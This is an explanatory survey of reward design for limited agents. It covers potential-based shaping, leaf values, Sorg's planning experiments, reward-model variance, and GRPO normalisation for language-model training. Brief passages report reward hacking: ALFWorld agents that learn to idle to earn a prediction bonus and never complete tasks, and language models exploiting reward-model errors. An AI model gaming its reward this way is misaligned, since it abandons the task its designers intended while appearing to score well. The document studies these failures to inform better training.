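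Designers rarely know V* exactly, but an approximation can be enough. In the corridor, a one-step planner still walks straight to the goal if each potential is wrong by less than 0.04. Even potentials of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would work, because in the first three cells the potential only has to rise towards the goal.

Errors can be more harmful elsewhere. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, considered a potential that differs from V* by ε. They constructed an environment in which the resulting one-step planner loses an amount of the order of

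γε/(1 − γ)

because small errors change which action looks best, and the planner repeats the mistake at every step. They also proved that a policy that is best over the next k steps from every state loses at most an amount of the order of

γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ)

With γ = 0.9, the factor in front of ε falls from 9 for one step to about 1.4 for five steps and 0.5 for ten.

This result doesn't quite apply to a planner that replans after every step, because the policy it follows need not be the best over any fixed stretch of k steps. A looser bound does apply. Looking k − 1 steps further ahead multiplies the error in the values by γᵏ⁻¹, so the loss is at most of the order of γᵏε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this is 5.9ε for five steps and 3.5ε for ten, so the bound still improves with longer lookahead, but more slowly than in the earlier result.

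Engineers call the same combination model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short way ahead and replans constantly. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025), a controller with a learned leaf value had to swing up a pendulum that was too heavy for its motor to lift in one go. It performed better with a longer horizon, because the plan depended more on the model and less on the imperfect leaf value. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) concludes that a few steps of lookahead suffice if the leaf value is reasonable, so designers should improve the leaf value rather than lengthen the horizon.

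Current agents that learn their own models also rely on leaf values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes TD-MPC2, which samples many action sequences, runs each through its learned model and scores it by the rewards over H steps plus γᴴ times a learned value of the final state. This leaf value lets TD-MPC2 keep H short, which limits how much the model's errors build up. In *TACTIC* (2026), a robot that plans whole-arm movements in a similar way completed a maze task in 6 of 10 trials with a learned leaf value and in 2 of 10 without it. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance.

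A potential can also describe what the agent knows. Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, studied planners that cannot observe the full state and instead keep a probability for each possible state. In their test problem, RockSample, the agent earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid. It can check a rock before deciding whether to sample it. With a short horizon and no shaping, it takes the certain 10 for leaving and misses the rocks.

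They tried three potentials, which favoured being certain about the rocks, being close to a rock of unknown quality, and resolving that uncertainty before leaving. All three improved the designer score at the shortest horizons, and none made it significantly worse at any horizon. The third was by far the best because it corrected the mistake that the short horizon caused. *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, similarly uses potentials to help agents that are uncertain about the model itself.

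Since one function can serve as both a leaf value and a potential, designers can take potentials from existing planning software. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) does this with heuristics that estimate the remaining cost of reaching a goal. These heuristics don't discount future costs, so the paper converts them first. If every step costs 1 and γ = 0.9, a goal 20 steps away has a discounted cost of about 8.8 instead of 20. Without the conversion, the learner would have to correct its values even if the heuristic were perfect.

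*Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) proposes choosing the potential to reduce how far ahead an agent has to plan. It bases the potential on estimates of V* and the values of actions under random play. The values under random play are much easier to estimate, so with limited data this potential might work better than one based on V* alone.

### What shaping cannot express

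Suppose two routes lead around an obstacle from s₀ to s_H, each taking H steps and earning no reward on the way. Both have a shaped return of γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), so no potential Φ can make a planner prefer one route to the other. A general reward function can, for example by adding 1 for a step on the left-hand route.

By Sorg's Theorem 6.1, general rewards can produce every return that shaping can. The converse is false because general rewards can depend on the whole path, while shaping depends only on where the path starts and ends. The result also appears in Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*.

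An exact planner gains nothing from this extra freedom. With Φ = V* it already acts optimally, and no reward can give a higher designer score. This assumes the designer can use any potential, including V*. If the designer must choose between a few simple potentials and a few simple bonuses, a bonus may still be better.

Exact planning is rarely feasible because the tree includes every possible next state and grows exponentially with the horizon. Practical planners approximate the tree, which causes errors that V* does not correct.

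Sparse Sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999, draws only C random next states for each action at each point in the tree. Its value estimates are therefore noisy, and they are too high on average because the planner takes the maximum over them. If two actions are both worth 0 but each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the higher estimate is 0.5 on average. The planner passes this inflated value up the tree, and taking the maximum at the next level can inflate it further. A longer horizon therefore reduces the error from ignoring later rewards but increases both the noise and the upward bias.

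UCT samples N paths instead of building the whole tree, and its average for an action includes early paths that began with that action but followed it with bad ones. Sorg calls this error search-control bias. Suppose a step leads to a junction where one continuation earns 1 and the other leads into a pit and earns 0. If UCT has tried the good continuation eight times and the pit twice, its average for the step is 0.8. It will then rank a route that always earns 0.85 above the step, although the step is worth 1 to an agent that avoids the pit.

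A general reward can fix this by adding 0.1 to the step towards the junction. Shaping cannot do the same, because the path loses any potential it gains on arriving at the junction when it leaves. The designer could instead raise the leaf value of the state where the pit path ends, but this would also make every other path that ends there look better.

### The Marble Maze experiments

Sorg and colleagues used Marble Maze to test whether this matters in practice. The maze is a 5-by-5 grid with eight pits and with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent gets a designer reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no reward for falling into a pit, and it returns to the start in both cases. Each run used a different random, solvable maze, and the agent learned its model of the maze by counting the outcomes of each action.

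An algorithm called PGRD (Policy Gradient for Reward Design) adjusted the agent's reward while the agent was acting. It estimates how a small change in each reward parameter would change the agent's action probabilities, and moves the parameters in the direction that increases the designer reward. The experiments compared four ways of helping the planner:

- general rewards, with a separate number for each combination of state, action and next state, adjusted by PGRD;
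- leaf values, in the form of a potential for each state, also adjusted by PGRD;
- leaf values that the agent learned with Sarsa, which estimates the values of states without considering how the planner will use them;
- the exact V* as the leaf value.

For Sparse Sampling, each move had a 20% chance of slipping sideways, and the planner drew only two outcomes for each action, so it missed the risk of slipping 64% of the time. Sorg and colleagues tested horizons from 1 to 4, with 100 runs for each learning curve. General rewards did better than both kinds of learned leaf values at every horizon and came close to optimal behaviour. The planner with V* did better at a horizon of 1 than at 3. Since V* already accounts for everything beyond the horizon, looking further ahead only added sampling errors.

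This is the opposite of the pendulum result, where a longer horizon made up for the controller's imperfect leaf value. Here the leaf value was perfect, but the tree above it was imperfect.

In the UCT experiments, moves never failed, which removed the sampling errors and left only the search-control bias. The planner sampled 100 paths per decision, with horizons from 1 to 15 and 50 runs per curve. General rewards again led to near-optimal behaviour at every horizon, and leaf values helped less at a horizon of 15 than at 5. At a horizon of 5, the leaf values that PGRD found worked better than V*. The ideal potential for an exact planner is therefore not always the best for a planner that makes other errors.

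The comparison favours general rewards because they had a few hundred usable parameters, against 25 potentials, which is enough for the designer to encode the solution directly in the reward. Elsewhere in the thesis, Sorg describes such a reward, which gives 0 for the action that a chosen policy would take and −1 for any other. An exact planner with this reward follows that policy at any horizon of at least 1, even with a wrong model. Near-optimal behaviour in Marble Maze may therefore be partly due to a reward that encoded the route and so reduced the need for planning.

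### The Othello experiments

Sorg's Othello experiments avoid this problem by giving both kinds of reward the same number of parameters. Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions, far too many to compute V*. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's pieces that they enclose in a line. Whoever has more pieces at the end wins. The designer reward is 1 if black wins, 0.5 for a draw and 0 otherwise, without discounting.

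Both players used UCT with 100 sampled paths per move. White always planned with the designer reward, while Sorg optimised black's reward over about 50,000 games. A position's score was a weighted sum over the squares, with a black piece counting as +1 and a white piece as −1, so there were 64 weights to learn. The potential-based reward added the change in this score at each move, while the general reward added the score itself. If black takes a corner early in a planned path and keeps it, the corner therefore contributes once to the potential-based reward but after every move to the general reward.

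Sorg also tested leaf values learned with Sarsa, both during these games and from a million games in which a simpler program played against itself. The results depended on the horizon, which counts both players' moves:

- At a horizon of 2, general rewards had no advantage over leaf values. Paths this short leave little room for search-control bias.
- At a horizon of 16, about a quarter of a game, general rewards did better than all the leaf values.
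- At a horizon of 32, about half a game, general rewards were ahead at the end of training. However, Sarsa's leaf values had done just as well after about 15,000 games before getting worse, and the difference between the best of each was not statistically significant.

Sorg suggests that at a horizon of 32, with only 100 paths, the search-control bias was too strong for either method to correct. More paths or a more detailed description of the board might restore the advantage, but Sorg did not test this. The decline of Sarsa's leaf values at horizons of 16 and 32 fits the Marble Maze result for V*. Sarsa estimates the true values, and better estimates need not make a flawed planner play better. PGRD measures success by the games the planner wins, and its rewards and leaf values improved steadily.

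Against a white player with a horizon of 2, the trained black player with a horizon of 16 scored about 0.94, and the horizon-2 player that used leaf values from self-play scored 0.88. The white player moves at random until the game is almost over, so these scores don't show how well either agent would do against a good opponent.

### Learned bonuses for Atari games

In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) applied PGRD on a larger scale. They used UCT to play 25 Atari games, with the game emulator as a perfect model, and trained a neural network to compute a reward bonus for each action from the last four screens. The bonus was not potential-based. UCT sampled 100 paths of 100 frames for each decision, choosing a new action every four frames.

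The bonus significantly improved the score in 18 of the 25 games. Computing it raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues also tested UCT without the bonus but with slightly more than 300 milliseconds per decision, used either to look twice as far ahead or to sample twice as many paths. In 15 of the 18 games, UCT with the bonus still outperformed the better of these two versions. The table shows some of the mean scores over 20 games.

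| Game | UCT | UCT with learned bonus | UCT with more planning (better of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,928 | 10,312 | 6,259 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 |

In Q*bert, a character that steps off the pyramid falls for many frames before it loses a life. The network learned to penalise the step itself, so the planner no longer had to search far enough ahead to reach the loss of life. In Asterix, planning further ahead worked better than using the network's reward bonus.

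The comparison includes only the time per decision, not the training, which took up to 5,000 games or a million steps for each game. Guo and colleagues also did not train a network to supply leaf values. Their results show that a learned reward can make up for limited planning, but cannot show how much of the gain a potential-based reward would have achieved.

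## Reward models that rank answers alike but train language models differently

A language model in training is also an agent with a reward. Its state is the prompt x, its action is the whole answer y, and the run ends once it has answered. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r(x, y). Trainers fit this network to human judgements about which of two answers is better, so that preferred answers tend to get higher scores. (How much such comparisons can reveal about a reward is a separate problem.)

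Two reward models can rank all answers the same way and still produce very different language models. Their optimal policies may differ, and even when they don't, one may train the language model far more slowly than the other.

### Which changes keep the optimum

Trainers don't simply maximise the score. A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, so they also penalise the language model for drifting away from its starting point, π_ref. The usual objective is

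E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own answers. It is zero if the model has not changed.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the objective for a single prompt turns it into

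β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r)

The policy affects only the second term, which is largest when π equals π_r.

Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the optimum stays the same. For a fixed β, no other change to the rewards of answers that the starting model can give has this property. If two rewards have the same optimum, the formula for r shows that they differ on these answers only by β times the difference between their log Z(x), which depends on the prompt alone. Adding f(x) is a case of potential-based shaping, with a potential of −f(x) for the prompt and 0 once the answer has ended the run.

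Rafailov and colleagues called two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is a policy. They used this form to train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Multiplying the reward by k, unlike adding a constant, changes the optimal policy. It has the same effect as dividing β by k, just as it has the same effect on a softmax agent as dividing the temperature by k. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the starting model gives the better one with probability 0.1. One reward model scores the answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. The second pair of scores is the first multiplied by 0.01, plus 0.50, and only the factor of 0.01 affects the optimal policy. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives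 the better answer more than 99.9% of the time under the first reward model and only 10.9% of the time under the second. The trainer would have to lower β to 0.001 for the second reward model to produce the same optimal policy as the first.

A reward shift that doesn't change the optimum can still make training noisier. Policy gradient methods sample answers and make each one more or less likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose a model gives the better of two answers 10% of the time, and its only adjustable number is the log-odds of that answer. With scores of 1 and 0, sampling the better answer raises this number by 0.9 and sampling the worse one doesn't change it, for an average change of 0.09. If the trainer adds 100 to both scores, the changes become +90.9 and −10. The average is still 0.09, but estimating it takes far more samples. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, such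 as the average score of several answers to the same prompt, which also removes any shift f(x) that depends only on the prompt.

### Reward variance and training speed

Now leave out the drift penalty, so that both reward models have the same optimum, which is always to give the better answer. If p is the probability of the better answer and r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, the gradient for the log-odds is

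p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

This is 0.09 for scores of 1 and 0, and 0.0009 for scores of 0.51 and 0.50. At the same learning rate, training with the second reward model takes 100 times as long, although both models rank the answers perfectly.

A higher learning rate would solve the problem if every prompt had the same small gap. But a reward model can use its whole range of scores and still barely distinguish between the answers that a particular language model tends to give. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the language model's own answers to a prompt. In the example, it is 0.09 for the first reward model and 0.000009 for the second.

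Their main theorem gives a lower limit on training time. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The average reward on a prompt then takes at least on the order of V^(−1/3) time to rise by a fixed amount, whether measured by the reward model or by the designer reward. A small variance was already known to imply a small gradient, but the gradient might have grown quickly once training began. The proof rules this out by showing that the higher derivatives are also small. The limit is loose in the example, where it rises only about 22-fold while the actual time rises 100-fold.

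For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the designer score. They also construct one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly but raises the score quickly, because it scores a single good answer much higher than all the others. Unlike the proof for the lower limit, this proof covers only a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer.

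In their experiments, a strong existing reward model served as the designer reward. They trained five reward models on its judgements, varying how many of the training examples came from the language model itself. They made a sixth by moving the designer reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They then normalised all the reward models to a common scale and used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, three times.

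The squeezed reward model was 100% accurate but had a variance of only 0.111, and raised the designer score much more slowly than less accurate models. The other five had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. After one pass through the data, the gain in designer score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. There were only six reward models, and one was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

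For the first couple of passes, training on a less accurate reward model gave a higher designer score than training on the designer reward itself, whose variance was 0.256. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the designer score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under the designer reward, and could fall when the language model exploited their errors. The best agent reward for this learner therefore depended on how long it trained, as it did for Sorg's fishing agent.

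How well a reward model works for training also depends on the language model. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to answer A and another only to answer B, and both answers are good. A language model that almost never writes B learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second, and the reverse holds for one that almost never writes A. Razin and colleagues proved this as a theorem, then compared four public reward models on language models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The reward model that raised the designer score most differed between language models. One reward model had the highest variance throughout and was the easiest to score well on, but it was too inaccurate for this to help the designer.

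Multiplying the scores is unlikely to fix the problem. When the variance is low, the true gradient is small compared with the sampling noise, and multiplying the scores enlarges both. In preliminary tests, it did not change the trends.

### Normalising within a group of answers

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for training language models to reason, rescales the rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of G answers, scores them, and gives answer i the advantage

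A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

where both statistics come from the same group. The advantage determines how strongly training makes each answer more or less likely.

Suppose one answer in a group of ten is better than the other nine. With scores of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the better answer has an advantage of 3 and each of the others has −1/3. With scores of 0.51 and 0.50, the mean is 0.501 and the standard deviation is 0.003, so the advantages are again 3 and −1/3.

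The trainer can thus multiply each prompt's scores by any positive number and add any other number without changing the updates, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The two reward models in the example are therefore behaviour-equivalent for this learner. This holds even with the drift penalty, because GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate term outside the reward (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026). When a prompt has only two answers, only their ranking matters, but with three or more different scores, the relative sizes of the gaps matter too.

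In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) worked out the exact size of the update when answers are scored as right (1) or wrong (0). If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. GRPO's update is σ times the difference between the average direction that favours the right answers and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. Subtracting the mean without dividing by σ gives an update of σ² times the same difference. The table gives the update sizes for groups of ten, taking this difference as 1.

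| Scores | Better answers in the group | Update without division | Update with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.3 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |

Division fixes slow training caused by small gaps between scores, but it cannot help when the group contains no better answer. All the advantages are then 0, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. If the model gives the better answer with probability 0.1, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that the answers would be all correct or all incorrect in 44% of groups of eight.

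### Objections to the division

The table also shows that division has the side effect of narrowing the gap between the two groups. The evenly split group's update is 2.8 times as large as the lopsided group's without division, but only 1.7 times as large with it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because it gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than they would have if training maximised average accuracy. With large groups, GRPO instead maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, where p is the success rate on each prompt. The best policy on any one prompt is still to answer correctly every time, but a model that cannot master all prompts will make different trade-offs between them.

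*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a remedy called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation and the division by the length of the answer. In the paper's experiments, wrong answers became much shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions at once, and dividing by length favours long wrong answers, these results provide little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

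Extra weight on hard questions may also be useful. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division on other grounds. It cites repeated observations that normalising makes training more stable and efficient, and explains them by treating the division as a step size that adapts to the objective's local curvature.

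A more serious objection is that if the difference between rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 is just an error in the reward model, GRPO still trains on it as strongly as on a real difference of 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a learned reward model. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative writing test. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

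The same contrast appears in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains language models to recommend items. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the standard deviation varies by a factor of at most 1.51 among groups that contain both rewards, so dividing by it changes little. But when the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, and only one recommendation in a group matches a named item, that recommendation gets the same advantage whether one person named the item or all 40 did. One training run with such rewards diverged. Another, which also controlled answer length, trained normally, and in some runs the division helped.

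Dividing by the standard deviation can even change the best policy for a single prompt if the reward depends on the other answers in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a diversity bonus under which the model should keep giving two different answers. The division shifted the mix of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the predicted mix.

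### Potential-style step rewards for agents

Language models now also act as agents that take many steps before they succeed or fail, so some trainers add rewards for single steps. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tried this in ALFWorld, a text-based environment with household tasks. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and its prediction earned an accuracy score Φ between 0 and 1. The step reward was

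λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

with λ = 0.1. Over a whole run these rewards telescope to λ(Φ_T − Φ₀), which is at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

With GRPO, training collapsed in every ALFWorld run that kept both this small bonus and the division by the standard deviation, at model sizes of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happens, so they predicted their next observation perfectly but used all 50 steps and never completed a task.

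The cause lies in groups where every attempt fails. In these groups, the task reward is the same for all attempts, and most of the remaining differences come from the step rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to full size, whatever the value of λ. Wang tried λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and found advantages of about 7 to 9 in all three cases, with final success rates of 0% to 1%.

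Wang's training setup treats every step as a separate sample and normalises up to 200 of them together, so a step can get a large advantage even if later steps would cancel its reward in the telescoping sum. The shaping theorem also doesn't apply to this bonus, because Φ depends on the agent's own predictions and need not be 0 at the end of a run.

Keeping the bonus but dropping the division restored the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary GRPO without the bonus. Without either the bonus or the division, it reached 52.6%, so the bonus had no measurable benefit. Keeping the division but leaving out groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Removing the division after a run had collapsed did not help. Most of these conditions had only one run and a quarter of the usual training budget, so small differences between them mean little, but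 a fall from about 50% to 0% is much too large to be noise.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also used step rewards but did not divide them by their standard deviation. Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. In a failed proof, the steps before the first error get one reward and all later steps get another. Kim and Yun interpret this as approximate potential-based shaping, where the potential is the chance that the proof so far can still be completed. They subtract the group's average success rate from each step reward and add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. With 64 attempts per problem, one prover improved from 56.7% to 59.2% on the MiniF2F benchmark but stayed at about 19% on ProofNet. These figures compare the prover before and after training, so they include any gain that rewards for complete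 proofs alone would have produced.

Normalising potential-style rewards can be harmless if the potential depends on success in the task. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model that can run code to crop or zoom an image before answering a question about it. They ask for its answer before and after it uses the tool, and reward the change in correctness. The model gains nothing by writing down the answer early, because that raises both scores. They normalise this reward separately from the reward for the final answer. Their model averaged 68.1% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best earlier model of this kind, but its training also differed in other ways.

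*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets the potential of a state to the average return of all attempts in the group that passed through it. The method computes γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for each step and normalises it among the actions taken from the same state. Subtracting the mean removes Φ(s), so the method compares actions by the potential of the state they lead to, much as a one-step planner with leaf values does. A failed attempt can therefore get credit for a step towards a state from which others succeeded.

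Zheng and colleagues state that they use the potentials as a training signal and do not claim that the potentials preserve the optimal policy. Yet the method avoids the collapse that Wang found, probably because its potentials come from task returns. If every attempt in a group fails, all the potentials are 0, leaving aside small penalties for invalid actions, so there are no differences to amplify.

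On familiar kinds of ALFWorld tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained this way succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.8% for the best earlier method. On unfamiliar kinds, it succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 90.2%. The potential signal helped only when Zheng and colleagues reduced its weight on tasks where the agent already succeeded often. At full weight on every task, it lowered success on familiar tasks from 89.7% to 87.6%.

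## Which changes preserve the performance of a given limited agent

Whether a change of reward affects a limited agent depends on how that agent turns rewards into actions. For example, a rescaling of the reward that slows plain policy gradient training a hundredfold has no effect on GRPO, and a Q-learner can fail to learn under shaping that does not change its optimal policy. In most cases, a change preserves behaviour if it alters the agent's internal quantities only in ways that do not affect how it chooses actions.

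### The test

An agent's internal quantities are whatever its next action depends on, such as a table of values, a learned model or the averages in a search tree. Suppose a new reward changes them in some regular way, for example by doubling them all. The agent behaves exactly as before if

- this relation between the old and new quantities holds at the start of the agent's life;
- every possible experience preserves the relation;
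- the action rule gives the same probabilities for the old quantities and the new ones.

The proof is by induction. The first action has the same probabilities under both rewards, so every possible first experience does too. That experience preserves the relation, so the second action has the same probabilities, and so on for the rest of the agent's life.

Scaling the reward by a positive constant k preserves the performance of a greedy Q-learner whose table starts at zero, because the table learned from the scaled reward is always k times the original. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ can change the same learner's performance, but only because both tables start at zero. If they started Φ(s) apart in each state s, updates would maintain that difference, and the learner would choose the same actions because the difference is the same for every action in a state.

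In the simplest case, the reward change does not alter the object an agent computes from, such as its exact action values. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything the agent computes from that object is then unchanged too. This result is less useful for learners, because a learner computes its actions from the rewards it receives rather than from exact values.

A change that fails the test can still be harmless in a particular environment, for example if the agent never reaches a state where its choices would differ.

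### Five agents and four changes

The table shows the test applied to five agents. The task never ends, so adding a constant cannot change the optimal policy. Both Q-learners start with all Q-values at zero. The planner and UCT know the transition probabilities and look H steps ahead without leaf values. The policy gradient agent adjusts its action probabilities directly by plain gradient ascent, weighting each action by its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). We assume for now that it knows the advantages exactly.

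| Agent | Multiply by k > 0 | Add a constant c | Shape with Φ | S'-redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy Q-learner | Same: all entries grow k-fold and keep their order | Different: acts as if its table started at −c/(1 − γ) | Different: acts as if its table started at Φ | Different: updates have the same average but different noise |
| Softmax Q-learner | Different: acts as if its temperature were T/k | Different: acts as if its table started at −c/(1 − γ) | Different: acts as if its table started at Φ | Different: updates have the same average but different noise |
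| Exact H-step planner | Same: all path values grow k-fold | Same: every path gains the same amount | Different: each path gains a leaf value of γᴴΦ(s_H) | Same: the planner averages over next states |
| UCT | Different: acts as if its exploration constant were C/k | Same: all actions at a node gain the same amount | Different: each path gains a leaf value of γᴴΦ(s_H) | Different: sampled returns have different noise |
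| Policy gradient, exact advantages | Different: acts as if its learning rate were k times as large | Same: advantages don't change | Same: Q and V both fall by Φ(s) | Same: Q and V don't change |

Shaping is the only added term that keeps the optimal policies the same in every environment, yet it affects four of the five agents. Adding a constant is a case of shaping, but it does not affect three of the agents. The planner and UCT are among these three because a constant potential gives every leaf the same value.

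The two Q-learners differ only in the first column. As Skalse and Abate note, the softmax rule gives the same policy only if the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount. The greedy rule also gives the same policy if the values are rescaled.

Each "different" in the first three columns has the same effect as changing one setting of the agent, so a designer can undo it by adjusting that setting. After shaping, a Q-learner behaves as before if its table starts at −Φ(s), as does a planner if its leaf values are −Φ(s_H). After scaling, the designer can multiply the temperature or UCT's exploration constant by k, or divide the policy gradient agent's learning rate by k.

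The last row overstates how well real policy gradient agents tolerate reward changes, because they have to estimate advantages from samples. Under potential shaping, PPO's critic must learn V − Φ instead of V, and an added constant makes the gradient noisier unless a baseline removes it. But scaling becomes harmless if the agent normalises its advantages, as GRPO does.

### The noise in redistributed rewards

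S'-redistribution keeps all exact action values the same but changes the rewards a learner uses to estimate them. The three rewards for the slippery step in the four-cell corridor (1 per attempt, either 1.25 or 0, and either 5 or −15) all average 1, but their standard deviations are 0, 0.5 and 8.

Suppose a greedy Q-learner starts with a table of zeros and a learning rate of 0.1, and slips on its first attempt, which happens with probability 0.2. Its entry for stepping forward rises to 0.1 under the first reward, stays at 0 under the second and falls to −1.5 under the third. Stepping back still has a value of 0, so under the third reward the learner steps back and, without random exploration, never tries to reach the goal again.

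No single setting of the agent undoes this. A smaller learning rate averages out more of the noise, but it also slows the rest of the agent's learning.

An exact planner is unaffected by S'-redistribution only if its model is correct. After a single slip, a planner that estimates the slip probability by counting would predict a reward of −15 for the next attempt. This problem does not arise in a deterministic environment, where S'-redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible transitions.

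### Different behaviour with the same score

A designer who only wants a good score doesn't need the agent to behave the same way under two rewards. Suppose an agent lives for 100 steps and the designer counts the berries it picks. Under one reward, the agent stays at the first bush it finds and picks one berry per step. Under the other, it searches for 50 steps and then picks two berries per step at a better bush. It collects 100 berries either way, so the two rewards are performance-equivalent, even though the agent behaves differently from the first step.

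The tie breaks if the agent lives one step longer, because the second reward then scores 102 and the first 101. It also breaks if the designer cares only about berries from the first bush, in which case the two rewards score 100 and 0. Behaviour-equivalent rewards would stay tied in both cases. Performance-equivalence covers more rewards than behaviour-equivalence, but a designer has to check it again whenever the task, the agent's lifetime or the designer reward changes.

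### Foraging with limited lookahead

The 2010 experiments by Sorg and colleagues show how much a different reward can improve a limited agent's performance, and when it doesn't help. The agent is a bird in a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are corridors, separated by walls and closed at the right-hand end. A worm lies at the closed end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another corridor. The designer reward is 1 per worm eaten, and the designer score is the average designer reward per step.

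In the first experiment, the bird sees where the worm is. It learns a model by counting the outcomes of its actions, plans d steps ahead and breaks ties at random. The longest trip takes six moves, eating takes a seventh step, and the reward arrives on the eighth. When d is below 8, the bird is sometimes too far from the worm to find any path with a reward, so all actions tie and it wanders.

The alternative rewards had the form

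R = β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. A positive β₂ rewards actions that it has not tried recently, so instead of wandering it searches the corridors systematically. Setting β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 gives back the designer reward.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward weights separately at each lookahead depth from 0 to 9, then tested them in 200 runs of 200,000 steps. Changing the reward did not help at depth 0, where the bird moved at random, or from depth 8 on, where it already acted optimally. It helped greatly at the depths in between, in some cases at least as much as adding two steps of lookahead.

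### Foraging with an incomplete view

In the second experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead but sees the worm only when they are in the same cell. The bird still learns its model as if it saw everything.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with the designer reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Planner with the best reward found | 0.0745 | 13 |
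| Planner that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 9 |

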